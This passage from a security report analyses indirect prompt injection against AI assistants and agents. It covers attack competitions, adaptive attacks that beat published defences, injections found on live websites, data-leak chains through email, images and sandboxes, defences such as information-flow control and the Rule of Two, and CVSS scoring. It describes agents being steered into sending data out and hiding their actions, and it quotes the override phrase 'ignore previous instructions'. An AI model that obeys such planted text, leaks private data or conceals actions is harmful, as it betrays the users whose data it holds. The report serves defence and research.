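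In the main phase, from December 2024 to February 2025, participants sent about 371,000 emails and the assistant retrieved 362,000 of them. The table follows those emails to the end:

| Stage | Emails that escaped detection | Emails that a defence detected |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the assistant | 180,000 | 183,000 |
| Made it call the email tool | 7,200 (4%) | 34,000 (19%) |
| Also got the address right | 6,100 | 28,600 |
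| Also got the content right | 3,000 (2%) | 21,400 (12%) |

About 3,000 emails succeeded, less than 1% of those sent. The detected emails were much better at steering the model, probably because explicit instructions are easier for the model to follow and for a detector to recognise. An attacker who softens the wording to avoid detection therefore gives up some control over the model.

### Agents with many tools

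*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a larger competition, which the security company Gray Swan AI ran in March and April 2025 with the UK AI Security Institute. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against agents built on 22 models, in 44 scenarios with simulated tools. More than 62,000 attempts made an agent break its rules, and participants managed this with every model in every scenario. Indirect injections succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed straight into the chat.

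These percentages depend on what the organisers counted. Dividing 62,000 successes by 1.8 million attempts gives about 3.4%, but the paper's overall average is 12.7% because it is calculated per user session, and a session can include several attempts.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Gray Swan competition that covered only indirect injection. Its 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the paper, so the test was not fully independent of the companies whose models it tested. But the organisers hid the models' names from participants.

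The later competition counted attempts instead of sessions, used different models and scenarios, and had a stricter rule that counted an attack only if the agent's final answer gave no sign of it. The drop from 27.1% to these figures therefore shouldn't be read as progress.

Both competitions tested models from 2025 or earlier. To test newer models, Abdelnabi and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write 500 emails using techniques that had worked in their competition. Of these, 90 (18%) made GPT-5.4-mini call the email tool and 10 (2%) made GPT-5.2 do so. The emails did not have to get past a separate detector, but the researchers never revised the ones that failed, so a persistent attacker could probably do better.

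### One attempt and many attempts

A low success rate per attempt protects an assistant only if the attacker cannot keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. An attacker needs about 460 attempts for a 90% chance of success at Claude Opus 4.5's rate of 0.5%, and 26 at Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of 8.5%.

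The formula assumes that every scenario is equally hard, but the results suggest otherwise. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 across 37 scenarios, an average of about 324 per scenario. If every attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, we would expect at least one success in about 30 scenarios, but participants succeeded in only 13. This comparison is rough because participants did not spread their effort evenly. Still, the 0.5% average probably understates the risk in some products and overstates it in others.

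LLMail-Inject measured persistence directly. The organisers counted how many of the teams that attempted a level eventually solved it, and how many emails a successful team sent before its first success:

| Defence | Teams that solved Level 4 against GPT-4o-mini | Average emails before first success on Level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shield | 60% | 55 |
| Spotlighting | 53% | Not reported |
| TaskTracker | 44% | 165 |
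| LLM judge | 32% | 535 |
| All four together | 17% | Not reported |

When the organisers later reran the detectors on the main phase's emails, the LLM judge caught 99.4% of those that had made the assistant call the tool. Yet almost a third of the teams that faced it on Level 4 got the profit forecast out, so an attacker who keeps trying can get past a detector that stops nearly every attack. On average, teams sent roughly ten times as many emails to beat the judge as to beat Prompt Shield. These averages leave out teams that gave up, and the numbers varied widely between teams.

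An attacker who sent 535 hostile emails to one employee would probably be noticed. But anyone can buy access to most commercial assistants, so an attacker can practise on their own account and send the victim only the finished attack. Success then depends on how often a finished attack works again. Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the models they had originally fooled, and at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. If each copy independently has a 50% chance of working, an attacker who sends three has an 88% chance that at least one will work. The real figure would probably be lower, because participants could see the whole conversation they were attacking, while an outsider cannot see the victim's mailbox.

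### Attacks fitted to a defence

Developers often test a defence against a fixed list of known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) instead tested 12 published defences against attacks designed for each one. Most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. For each defence, a program repeatedly proposed an attack, scored the result, and used the score to propose a better one. In the paper's search method, a language model suggested changes and the program kept the most promising versions.

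Two of the 12 defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, address only jailbreaking. The table covers seven of the others, which address prompt injection:

| Defence | How it works | Success of fitted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off trusted text from untrusted text | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to resist injections | 96% |
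| Protect AI, PromptGuard | Classify text as safe or unsafe | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Classifies text as safe or unsafe | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model a second time without the user's request and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the design |

For Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, the fixed attacks in a standard benchmark had succeeded as little as 1% of the time.

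Results for Meta SecAlign, which also appears in LLMail-Inject, show how much attack success depends on the attacker. Its developers reported a success rate of 2% on a fixed benchmark. The rate was 32% when Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed emails that participants in their competition had written for other models, and 96% for attacks fitted to Meta SecAlign. The three tests used different tasks, so the comparison is loose, but that probably doesn't explain such large gaps.

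Nasr and colleagues gave their attacks a large computing budget to find out whether an attack could break each defence, not how much effort it would take. Their percentages are therefore more comparable to LLMail-Inject's team success rates than to its success rate per email. Against the classifiers, the automated search also received the detector's confidence score after each try, which a commercial assistant would not normally reveal. But attackers can succeed without that score. In a separate test with limited feedback, more than 500 people collectively succeeded in every one of a selected set of scenarios, while the automated search succeeded in 69%.

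The best result for defenders comes from the second phase of LLMail-Inject, for which the organisers strengthened the defences and blocked close copies of earlier attacks. No email got past the combined defences when the assistant ran on GPT-4o-mini. That phase used only Levels 1 and 2, where attackers had to make the assistant send a fixed word, so the result does not cover data theft. But those levels were not necessarily easier, because teams attacking GPT-4o-mini in the main phase had the least success on Level 1.

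Nasr and colleagues, by contrast, report that their attacks still worked against several detectors combined. Both findings can be right, because participants in LLMail-Inject wrote emails for five weeks, mostly by hand, while Nasr and colleagues could run an automated search with detailed feedback. The LLMail-Inject organisers also changed several defences at once, so they cannot tell which change helped.

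### Why an injection rate is not a leak rate

An injection succeeds when the model does what the planted text asks, but data leaks only if the assistant can also reach private data and has a way to send it out. If an assistant retrieves a hostile email for half of an employee's questions and follows its instructions in one of every twenty of those cases, the injection succeeds for 2.5% of questions. When the email asks for an image, nearly all of those successes become leaks if the interface loads images from anywhere, and none do if it loads no outside images and the assistant has no other way to send data out.

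A model follows an injected instruction with some probability, while an exit is usually either open or closed for a given product and configuration. Two products built on the same model could therefore have the same injection rate and very different leak rates.

The competitions gave attackers a ready-made way to get data out. In LLMail-Inject, the simulated assistant could send email without asking anyone, whereas Microsoft's Copilot normally asks the user first. The results therefore probably overstate the risk of a leak through sent email in Copilot. They don't measure the risk of leaks through images or saved files, the routes that EchoLeak and ReLeak used, because the simulated assistant had neither.

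Many of the harmful actions in the other competitions were not leaks. In one of Dziemian and colleagues' scenarios, for example, the injected text made the agent mark an urgent email as read, so the user would miss a deadline. The 2025 Gray Swan competition did report confidentiality breaches separately. Indirect injections caused a breach in 29.8% of sessions, but the environment was simulated and the organisers had chosen the tools.

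Dziemian and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the assistant also hides it, which lowers their published figures. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in about half of those, which gives the published 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 carried out the action in 1% to 3% of attempts. A data leak does harm even if the assistant mentions it afterwards, so the higher figures are more relevant to defenders.

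### Injected instructions on live websites

The competitions measure what motivated people can do when invited to attack. To find out what real attackers are doing, Google searched Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion public web pages, and published the results in April 2026. A program looked for common injection phrases, Google's Gemini model judged whether each one seemed out of place, and people checked what remained. Most of the initial matches were harmless, such as security articles that quoted injections as examples.

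Most of the genuine injections were pranks, attempts to make assistants recommend a business, or requests that AI systems stay away. A small number aimed to steal data, and the example Google gives appears to be a website author's experiment. Google found few pages using the data-theft techniques that researchers published in 2025, and concluded that attackers had not yet used that research at scale.

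Google reports that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It does not give the number of pages behind this figure or say how many of the new injections aimed to steal data, so the increase is evidence of growing interest among attackers but does not show that theft increased.

Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) covers Google's findings alongside those of Forcepoint, a security company that published in the same week. Forcepoint found a page with full instructions for a PayPal payment, aimed at agents that can spend money, and another that steered agents towards a donation page. A third injection seemed to be a test, perhaps to see which AI systems would respond. Neither team found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, but Forcepoint saw the same templates on several domains, which it took as a sign of organised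 tools.

In July 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found two live campaigns that tried to make agents pay in cryptocurrency. Zscaler tested 26 models on the malicious content, and four made the payment. This is stronger evidence than finding the text on a page, because it shows that a real attacker's instructions can work. But the payments took place in Zscaler's own test environment, so they do not show that anyone lost money. By August, criminals were developing tools for such attacks, according to *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026).

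There is therefore good evidence that people plant instructions for AI systems, but weaker evidence that those instructions work on real users. Neither Google nor Forcepoint reports a confirmed victim. The criminal campaigns were also mostly meant to obtain payments, which requires an agent that can spend money, while the attack chains in this report are used to steal data.

These searches would also miss attacks like EchoLeak and ReLeak, which began with a private email, because web archives do not include private email. Both emails also read like ordinary office requests, so a search for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" would not have found them. Google acknowledges that its method misses uncommon wording and that Common Crawl leaves out most social media.

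Google expects attacks to increase. It argues that assistants once followed malicious instructions too unreliably for attacks to be worthwhile, but that they are now more capable and attackers can use AI to automate their work. Cato's use of AI agents to develop ReLeak is an early example of such automation, though by researchers rather than attackers.

### What "no evidence of exploitation" can show

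Microsoft reported no known attacks through EchoLeak or SearchLeak, and according to Fadilpašić, Cato's researchers found no evidence of any through ReLeak.

A statement that no attack was found is only as strong as the speaker's chance of noticing one. Suppose there was a 10% chance that someone had exploited a flaw before the repair. Finding nothing lowers that chance to about 1% if the investigation would have detected an attack nine times out of ten, but only to about 9% if it would have detected one time in ten.

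Cato's statement is weak evidence on this test. A security company can see its own experiments and perhaps some of its customers' networks, but not Microsoft's records or other companies' mailboxes. Microsoft is in a much better position, because its own servers sent the last request to the attacker in all of these chains:

| Chain | Service that contacted the attacker's server | What the customer might find |
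|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Teams | The hostile email, and a browser request to Teams with the stolen text in it |
| SearchLeak | Bing | The URL that the victim opened, and a browser request to Bing |
| ReLeak, image | Bing | The hostile email, and a browser request to a Microsoft service |
| ReLeak, saved file | A background service | The hostile email, and a document with a suspicious URL |
| ReLeak, code sandbox | Copilot's sandbox | The hostile email |

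The customer's evidence is hard to use because an investigator would need to know the attack method before searching it. The clearest record of a theft would be in the attacker's own server logs.

Microsoft could search its records for the pattern researchers reported, such as a Bing request containing an outside URL with a long string of text. Whether that would find a real attack depends on how long Microsoft keeps its logs and how detailed they are. The search would also miss an attacker who used a different relay. In the statement on EchoLeak quoted in Windows Central's *Researchers uncover first "zero-click" attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Microsoft does not say which records it checked or what period they covered.

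EchoLeak took about five months to fix and CoSnitch about eight, so someone else also had time to find the flaws. Independent discovery happens often enough to take seriously. Samoilenko and Rehberger found the same image leak in ChatGPT in the spring of 2023, and Rubrik and Cato both broke out of Copilot's code sandbox in the summer of 2026. A criminal who found a similar flaw would have had no reason to report it.

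On the other hand, widespread theft through these chains seems unlikely. Aim spent months on EchoLeak, and a criminal can often get into a mailbox with an ordinary phishing email for much less effort. An attacker who did spend that time would probably use the method sparingly, against valuable targets, to avoid drawing attention to it. But the public statements give too little detail to rule out a few targeted cases.

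## Which defences break the chain, and which only make it harder?

A defence usually breaks a leak chain if ordinary code decides what to block, and only makes the attack harder if a model decides. An attacker can reword an email until a model misjudges it, but rewording doesn't help against a fixed rule, such as never loading an image from an outside server. To get past the rule, the attacker has to find a case it doesn't cover.

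### Defences that rely on a model's judgement

An injection classifier is meant to catch the planted instruction before the assistant reads it. Microsoft's classifier missed the EchoLeak email, and attacks that Nasr and colleagues tailored to published classifiers usually got past them.

A strict classifier also blocks legitimate work. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that an agent built on DeepSeek-v4-Pro completed 89.5% of its tasks when nobody was attacking it, but 54.4% with the classifier PIGuard switched on. PIGuard stopped every attack in a fixed set, but adaptive attacks succeeded 8.2% of the time, more often than the fixed attacks had against the unprotected agent.

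Other defences leave the hostile text in place and try to make the model ignore it. A developer can mark the text as data or repeat the user's request after it. *AgentSys* (2026) compares several defences on AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which an agent does office, banking, travel and messaging tasks while some of the data it reads contains injections. The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini:

| Defence | Tasks completed without attacks | Attacks that succeeded |
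|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 30.7% |
| Repeating the user's request | 63.2% | 14.7% |
| Spotlighting (marking external text as data) | 59.9% | 35.2% |
| Tool filter | 61.5% | 8.3% |

The main attraction of these defences is that they only slightly reduce task completion. Spotlighting did no better than no defence in this test, though the model is old and small.

The tool filter did best. At the start of a task, it uses a model to pick the tools the task needs and removes the rest, which can include the tools an attacker would use to send data out. The model chooses before it reads any outside text, so a hostile email cannot influence the choice. The filter doesn't help when the task needs the dangerous tool, because an assistant that has to send one email can still send another.

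Vendors also train models to resist injections. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes using automated attackers, trained by reinforcement learning, to find weaknesses in the browser agent ChatGPT Atlas before criminals do. But a model that resists every known attack may still fail against a new one. A second model that reviews incoming text has the same limit, and because it also has to read the hostile text, an attacker can try to deceive both models at once.

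Willison considers even a detector that catches 99% of attacks inadequate, though it still makes attacks harder when combined with other defences.

### Rules that code enforces

For each rule, the table lists the link in the chain that it removes when it works, a known failure or gap, and what users give up.

| Rule | Link removed | Known failure or gap | What users lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| No external images in answers | The automatic image request | Copilot's URL filter missed a notation in EchoLeak | Legitimate pictures |
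| Sanitising the answer before every update of the page | The request that leaves during streaming | Copilot sanitised only the finished answer in SearchLeak | Some speed |
| A CSP without domains that fetch URLs on request | The relay | Copilot's list included Teams and Bing | Images and previews from those services |
| No outside email in the model's context | The instruction in an email | Hostile text can also arrive in a search query, as in SearchLeak | Answers about mail from customers and suppliers |
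| An outbound allowlist for tools | The request to the attacker's server | An approved server accepted uploads to the attacker's account in Claudy Day | Every site that is not on the list |
| A check on where a URL came from | Stolen text in a URL | ZombieAgent used ready-made URLs that needed no alteration | Quick access to unverified pages |
| The user's approval | Any action that triggers the question | Continue asked about a page the user had just requested | Time and attention |

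Gemini does not display external images in its answers, so an image like EchoLeak's would not load there. It still allows hyperlinks, so an injected instruction could put private data in a URL for the user to click. Blocking images also has no effect on tools, and Miggo's calendar chain against Gemini didn't need an image.

Hyperlinks are harder to remove than images because people use them to check an assistant's sources. In Slack, a program can at least turn off link previews in the messages it posts, as Willison (2024) notes, citing Rehberger.

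Claudy Day got past an allowlist for tools by uploading data to Anthropic's API. Two months before Oasis Security published it, PromptArmor had used the same kind of upload to take files from Claude Cowork, another Anthropic product, as Willison reported in January 2026. A stricter rule would also check the account, for example by letting the sandbox use only the customer's own credentials. Email is harder to restrict this way. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a sandbox that permits email traffic, where an injected instruction can still send private data in a plausible message.

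### Checking where a URL came from

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains why the company did not settle for a list of trusted websites. Redirects on legitimate sites can defeat such a list, and a strict one would produce frequent warnings, which teach people to click through without reading.

OpenAI checks the whole URL instead. It keeps an index of public web pages, built by a crawler that has no access to users' conversations or accounts. If the exact URL is in the index, the agent may open it automatically, because a URL that existed before the conversation is unlikely to contain anything from it. Otherwise, the agent has to try another site, or the user sees a warning that the URL may include information from the conversation.

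The crawler would almost certainly never have seen a URL that ends in a customer's account number, so the agent would not open it silently, whatever its domain. The check is also stricter than the rule that ZombieAgent defeated, because a ready-made URL from an attacker's email must now already be public before the agent will open it silently.

This defence has a drawback for pages the crawler hasn't seen, such as one published that morning or one that only people with the address can find. According to OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection*, the mechanism, Safe Url, covers page visits and bookmarks in Atlas, and searches and page visits in Deep Research.

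OpenAI claims only that the check prevents silent leaks through the URL itself. The agent's choice among several public URLs can still leak a few bits of data, as with the ready-made URLs in ZombieAgent. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* therefore suggests that the agent not fetch the same URL repeatedly in one session. It also warns that some OpenAI developers might not know about the check and might build features without it. OpenAI's log viewer had a gap of this kind.

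OpenAI also offers a broader restriction called Lockdown Mode, which it began rolling out to personal accounts in June 2026. According to its help page, quoted by Willison (2026), the mode limits outbound requests to stop the final stage of a leak. It does not keep injected instructions out, so a hostile file could still make an answer wrong.

### Asking the user

Code can guarantee that the assistant asks before it acts, but the protection then depends on the user's answer. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes "confirmation fatigue", in which people who see many security prompts begin to approve them without thinking. Willison mentions that even Troy Hunt, a well-known security researcher, fell for a phishing email when he was tired from jet lag.

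An approval prompt is more useful when it appears rarely and shows the user what data would be sent and where. For example, when Safe Url detects that information from the conversation is about to reach another party, it either shows the user that information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request.

The text of the confirmation prompt needs protection as well. If the model describes its own action, an injected instruction can make that action sound harmless. Kolluri and colleagues suggest building the prompt from labels that record where the data came from and that an attacker cannot change.

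### The EchoLeak paper's table of defences

Reddy and Gujral include a matrix of eight defences against six parts of an EchoLeak-style attack, with a tick where a defence works and a cross where it fails. The caption calls the matrix theoretical and describes what they expect. In the discussion, however, they explain a tick as full coverage "in our tests", and in the limitations section they write that they ran no experiments. The matrix is therefore best read as a set of predictions. Some of them conflict with evidence from elsewhere:

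| Defence | Prediction | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tagging external text | Works even when the hostile email gets past the classifier | Doubtful, since fitted attacks beat Spotlighting more than 95% of the time |
| Signed image proxy | Stops the zero-click leak | Wrong for GitHub's proxy, which accepted every signed URL in CamoLeak |
| Strict CSP | Stops the zero-click leak | Right for images if no listed domain fetches URLs on request, but irrelevant to ReLeak's saved files and sandbox |
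| Answering from internal sources by default | Does not stop the zero-click leak | Probably wrong, because the hostile email would not reach the model |
| Allowing only approved output formats | Does not stop an automatic image request | Depends on whether the approved formats include images |

The fourth prediction also conflicts with the paper's text, where Reddy and Gujral write that EchoLeak "fails by design" if the assistant never uses email from unknown senders to answer questions about internal projects. The matrix is still a useful list of what to test, but a team should not cite its ticks as results.

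### Information-flow control: following one request

Each rule above covers one way data can leave, whereas information-flow control tracks the data itself. The software labels each piece of data with where it came from and who may read it, and anything derived from that data inherits the labels. Before a tool runs, ordinary code compares the labels with a policy and allows or blocks the call.

For assistants, the technique builds on a two-model pattern that Willison proposed in 2023. A planning model receives the user's request and calls the tools but does not read outside text. That text goes to a quarantined model, which has no tools. The planner refers to the quarantined model's output by a variable name, so it can pass the output on without reading it.

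Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present a Microsoft system of this kind called FIDES. One of their examples is a user who asks an assistant to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to their manager. A hostile email in the mailbox contains an instruction to send private mail to an outsider. FIDES could handle the request as follows:

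1. FIDES labels the request as trusted because it comes from the user.
2. The planner calls the email tool. FIDES labels the text of the emails as untrusted, stores it in variables and shows the planner only the variables' names.
3. The planner asks the quarantined model to summarise the variables. That model reads the hostile instruction but has no tool to carry it out, so the worst it can do is write a bad summary. FIDES labels the summary as untrusted too.
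4. The planner asks to send the summary to the manager. The policy code finds that nothing untrusted influenced the decision to send or the choice of recipient, so it allows the call.

An ordinary assistant would have read the emails itself, so under the same policy its context would count as untrusted and the code would block the message to the outsider. The code would also block the legitimate message to the manager, which is why FIDES hides the text of the emails in variables.

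Another policy limits who may receive the data. Suppose the employee, the manager and a supplier may read one email, and only the employee and the supplier may read another. Only the employee and the supplier may then read a summary of both. Enforcing this policy on every message would stop the employee from sending the summary to their own manager. FIDES can waive the policy when the decision to send came from trusted text, on the assumption that the user meant to share the information.

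### CaMeL and the address in the email

The two-model pattern has a weakness when a detail of the action comes from outside text. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, illustrates this with a request to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder. A hostile email could make the quarantined model extract the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The planner would then send the reminder there without seeing any injected instruction.

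Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), addresses this weakness. The planner writes its whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python, and CaMeL's own interpreter runs it. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that the interpreter tags every value with its sources and permitted readers. The interpreter can therefore trace the address to the email. If the policy allows messages only to trusted recipients, the interpreter stops and asks the user about an unknown address.

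CaMeL and FIDES handle plans that depend on the contents of emails differently. CaMeL's program can include alternatives, and outside data can affect which one runs but cannot add steps. FIDES lets the planner open a variable and read it, but then treats everything the planner does afterwards as influenced by untrusted text. FIDES can also limit the quarantined model to a yes or no answer, for example to whether an email asks for a meeting. An attacker can still falsify that answer, but has only one bit of influence over the plan.

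### What the labels do not cover

Costa and colleagues check policies before tool calls and treat the reply to the user as harmless. This is a serious gap for the chains in this report, because the quarantined model reads private emails and hostile instructions together and could put private text into the URL of an image in its summary. If the assistant displayed the summary and the chat window loaded external images, the data would leak without a tool call, as in EchoLeak. Costa and colleagues note that developers can apply the policies to replies too. Blocking external images would also prevent this leak.

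FIDES and CaMeL both assume that the user's request is trustworthy. In SearchLeak and Claudy Day, the attacker's text arrived as the user's query, so both defences would have treated it as trusted. To prevent this, a page that lets a URL supply a prompt has to label that prompt as untrusted.

FIDES also allows some indirect leaks. An outsider who can see which tools the assistant calls may learn something from the sequence, even if no private text appears in it. Costa and colleagues accept this because a rule against all such leaks would forbid most useful actions once the assistant had read anything private.

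The labels can also disappear when several agents work together. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One read a database of job applicants, one sent messages, and the third coordinated them. The user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of the applicants on Slack, but an entry in the database contained a hostile instruction. The coordinating agent put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The messaging agent sent the summary to the colleague and also emailed it to an outside address.

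Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering", because untrusted text becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to the next. Their fix, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and outside data through separate channels and keeps the labels attached. They tested it with five models on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time when each agent had its own CaMeL, and never with multi-CaMeL.

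The paper's tests ran CaMeL without any data policies, so the results cover only its protection of the plan. The paper also cautions that zero successful attacks may not show that a defence works, since GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in the benchmark with no defence. Multi-CaMeL also inherits a known flaw in CaMeL's interpreter, which can miss some cases where a value depends on untrusted data.

### What the guarantee costs

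Costa and colleagues measured the cost on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table gives the share of tasks that each agent completed when nobody was attacking it:

| Type of task | No policies | Policies on an ordinary agent | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

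With policies enabled, no attack that violated them succeeded. Without policies, 152 injections succeeded against the ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES, so the two-model design alone did not stop every attack. FIDES restored much of the function that the policies had removed, except in travel tasks, where many tools could already run in an untrusted context.

A defender would want to block some of the lost tasks. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is what an attacker wants it to do. No policy can allow that safely unless the software has a record of who wrote the file. Other failures came from the model, which confused variable names or opened variables unnecessarily. With OpenAI's reasoning model o1, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks instead of 41%.

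CaMeL reduced task completion more with a weaker model. In the *AgentSys* comparison on GPT-4o-mini, it stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 30.0% of tasks, compared with 63.5% with no defence. That paper presents a rival system, so the comparison is not independent. *ToolFence* (2026) also found CaMeL much slower than defences that only filter text or adjust the prompt. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the loss in task completion was generally smaller for the strongest models, so the 2025 figures probably overstate the loss a company would see now.

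Kolluri and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, argue that such comparisons are unfair to information-flow control. The unprotected agent in a benchmark acts without asking the user, whereas a real product without these labels often has to ask for approval before each consequential action. So they counted the approvals each agent needed. With o3-mini, an agent that asked before every such action needed about 48 approvals over the tasks it completed, and FIDES needed about 19 for a similar completion rate. When neither agent could ask, the first completed 24.3% of tasks and FIDES completed 50.1%.

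The paper's own agent, Prudentia, knows the policies and plans around them, and it completed 59.1% of tasks without asking the user. It can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of data once. If an email contains ten jobs, the user approves the email instead of each action. This reduces fatigue, but a user who vouches for a hostile email lets all of its instructions through.

Kolluri and colleagues assumed that users would approve legitimate requests and refuse malicious ones. If real users are less careful, an agent that asks less often has a further advantage, because unnecessary questions make people worse at answering the important ones.

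### The Rule of Two

Information-flow control requires a vendor to label data and rebuild the assistant's planner. A team that can't do this can limit which powers the assistant has at once. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) proposes that, until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have at most two of three properties in one session: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change something or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions.

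Meta applies the rule to an email assistant that could receive a hostile message:

- **Limit the input.** The assistant reads only messages from trusted senders, so the injected instruction never reaches it.
- **Limit the data.** The assistant works in a test environment with nothing private in it, so it has nothing worth stealing.
- **Limit the actions.** The assistant writes only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft before it goes out.

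The rule extends Willison's lethal trifecta, which covers only data theft, to other harm an agent can do. *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) calls it the best practical advice available while no reliable defence against injection exists. Willison later updated the piece to add an objection. Meta's original diagram marked every pair of properties as "Safe", as Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes, but an agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do damage even without private data, such as deleting files or posting messages. Meta accepted the point, revised the diagram and described the rule as a minimum requirement.

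It is also hard to decide which input to trust. A company might trust its own customer database, but ForcedLeak began with text that a stranger had typed into a web form and Salesforce had stored in that database. The assistant's memory creates a similar problem for rules that apply to one session at a time, since ZombieAgent showed that a new session may already be affected by an earlier one.

Meta acknowledges that a user may approve a warning without reading it, and that the rule does not fit agents that run in the background with nobody available to approve actions. Meta also allows an agent to change its powers during a session. For example, an agent could browse the web, then lose its ability to communicate externally before it opens internal systems. This order is safe only if the agent can't regain that ability while hostile text from the web is still in its context.

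The rule also works only if the team knows every way that data can leave. Copilot read outside email and private files, and it also had the third property because its answers could load images through Teams. Before EchoLeak, a reviewer might reasonably have missed this and decided that Copilot satisfied the rule because it asked the user before sending anything.

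## How severe is a chain whose separate flaws look minor?

Security teams usually repair the flaws with the highest severity scores first. This works poorly for leak chains, because each flaw may have a low score, or none, while the whole chain can leak everything in a mailbox. Scorers can also disagree about the whole chain. Microsoft rated SearchLeak 6.5 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) rated it 7.5. Microsoft also labelled it "critical", although on the CVSS scale that label applies only to scores of 9.0 and above.

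### How CVSS turns a flaw into a number

Under CVSS version 3.1, which both scorers used, the base score depends on eight fields, and three of them explain most of the differences between leak chains. User interaction records whether someone other than the attacker has to do something, such as open a URL. Confidentiality records how much private data the attacker obtains, as None, Low or High. Scope records whether the harm crosses from one security authority to another. The *User Guide* (2019) from FIRST, the US non-profit that owns CVSS, gives the example of a flaw in a virtual machine that lets an attacker read files on the host computer.

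CVSS v3.1 gives each value a numerical weight. A network attack has a weight of 0.85, low complexity 0.77, and no need for an account 0.85. User interaction has a weight of 0.85 if no user has to act and 0.62 if one does. In NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations*, the exploitability part of the score is 8.22 times the product of these four weights, which comes to 3.887 without user interaction and 2.835 with it.

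A high loss of confidentiality has a weight of 0.56. If there is no other harm, the impact part of the score is 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595 when the scope is unchanged and 7.52 × (0.56 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.56 − 0.02)¹⁵ = 3.993 when it changes. When the scope changes, the formula also multiplies the total by 1.08. The score is the result rounded up to the next tenth.

| Must the user act? | Scope | Harm besides high confidentiality loss | Calculation | Score |
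|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Unchanged | None | 2.835 + 3.595 = 6.430 | 6.5 |
| No | Unchanged | None | 3.887 + 3.595 = 7.482 | 7.5 |
| Yes | Changed | None | 1.08 × (2.835 + 3.993) = 7.374 | 7.4 |
| No | Changed | None | 1.08 × (3.887 + 3.993) = 8.510 | 8.6 |
| No | Changed | Low loss of integrity | 1.08 × (3.887 + 4.717) = 9.292 | 9.3 |

The first row is Microsoft's score for SearchLeak and the last is its score for EchoLeak. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Microsoft gave ReLeak's sandbox chain 8.6. Escaping a sandbox is a standard example of a change of scope, so that score probably comes from the combination in the fourth row, although other combinations of fields also produce 8.6.

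### Why SearchLeak has two scores

Microsoft and NVD agree on seven of the eight fields for SearchLeak and differ on user interaction. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Microsoft Corporation* (2026), a comparison dated 18 June, lists that field as "Required" for Microsoft and "None" for NVD. NVD's stated reason is "User Interaction not identified".

NVD bases its scores on public information, and at first there was very little. Microsoft's description was one sentence that did not mention a click. According to CVEFeed's *CVE-2026-42824*, NVD added its score on 8 June, a week before Varonis explained the attack. NVD's analyst could have noticed the click in Microsoft's list of field values, which was in the record from 4 June. The victim had to open a URL, so 6.5 is the better of the two scores.

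Press accounts of the scores vary. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026) gives both scores and explains why they differ. The Next Web reported that the NVD entry also showed 6.5, but this conflicts with NVD's comparison.

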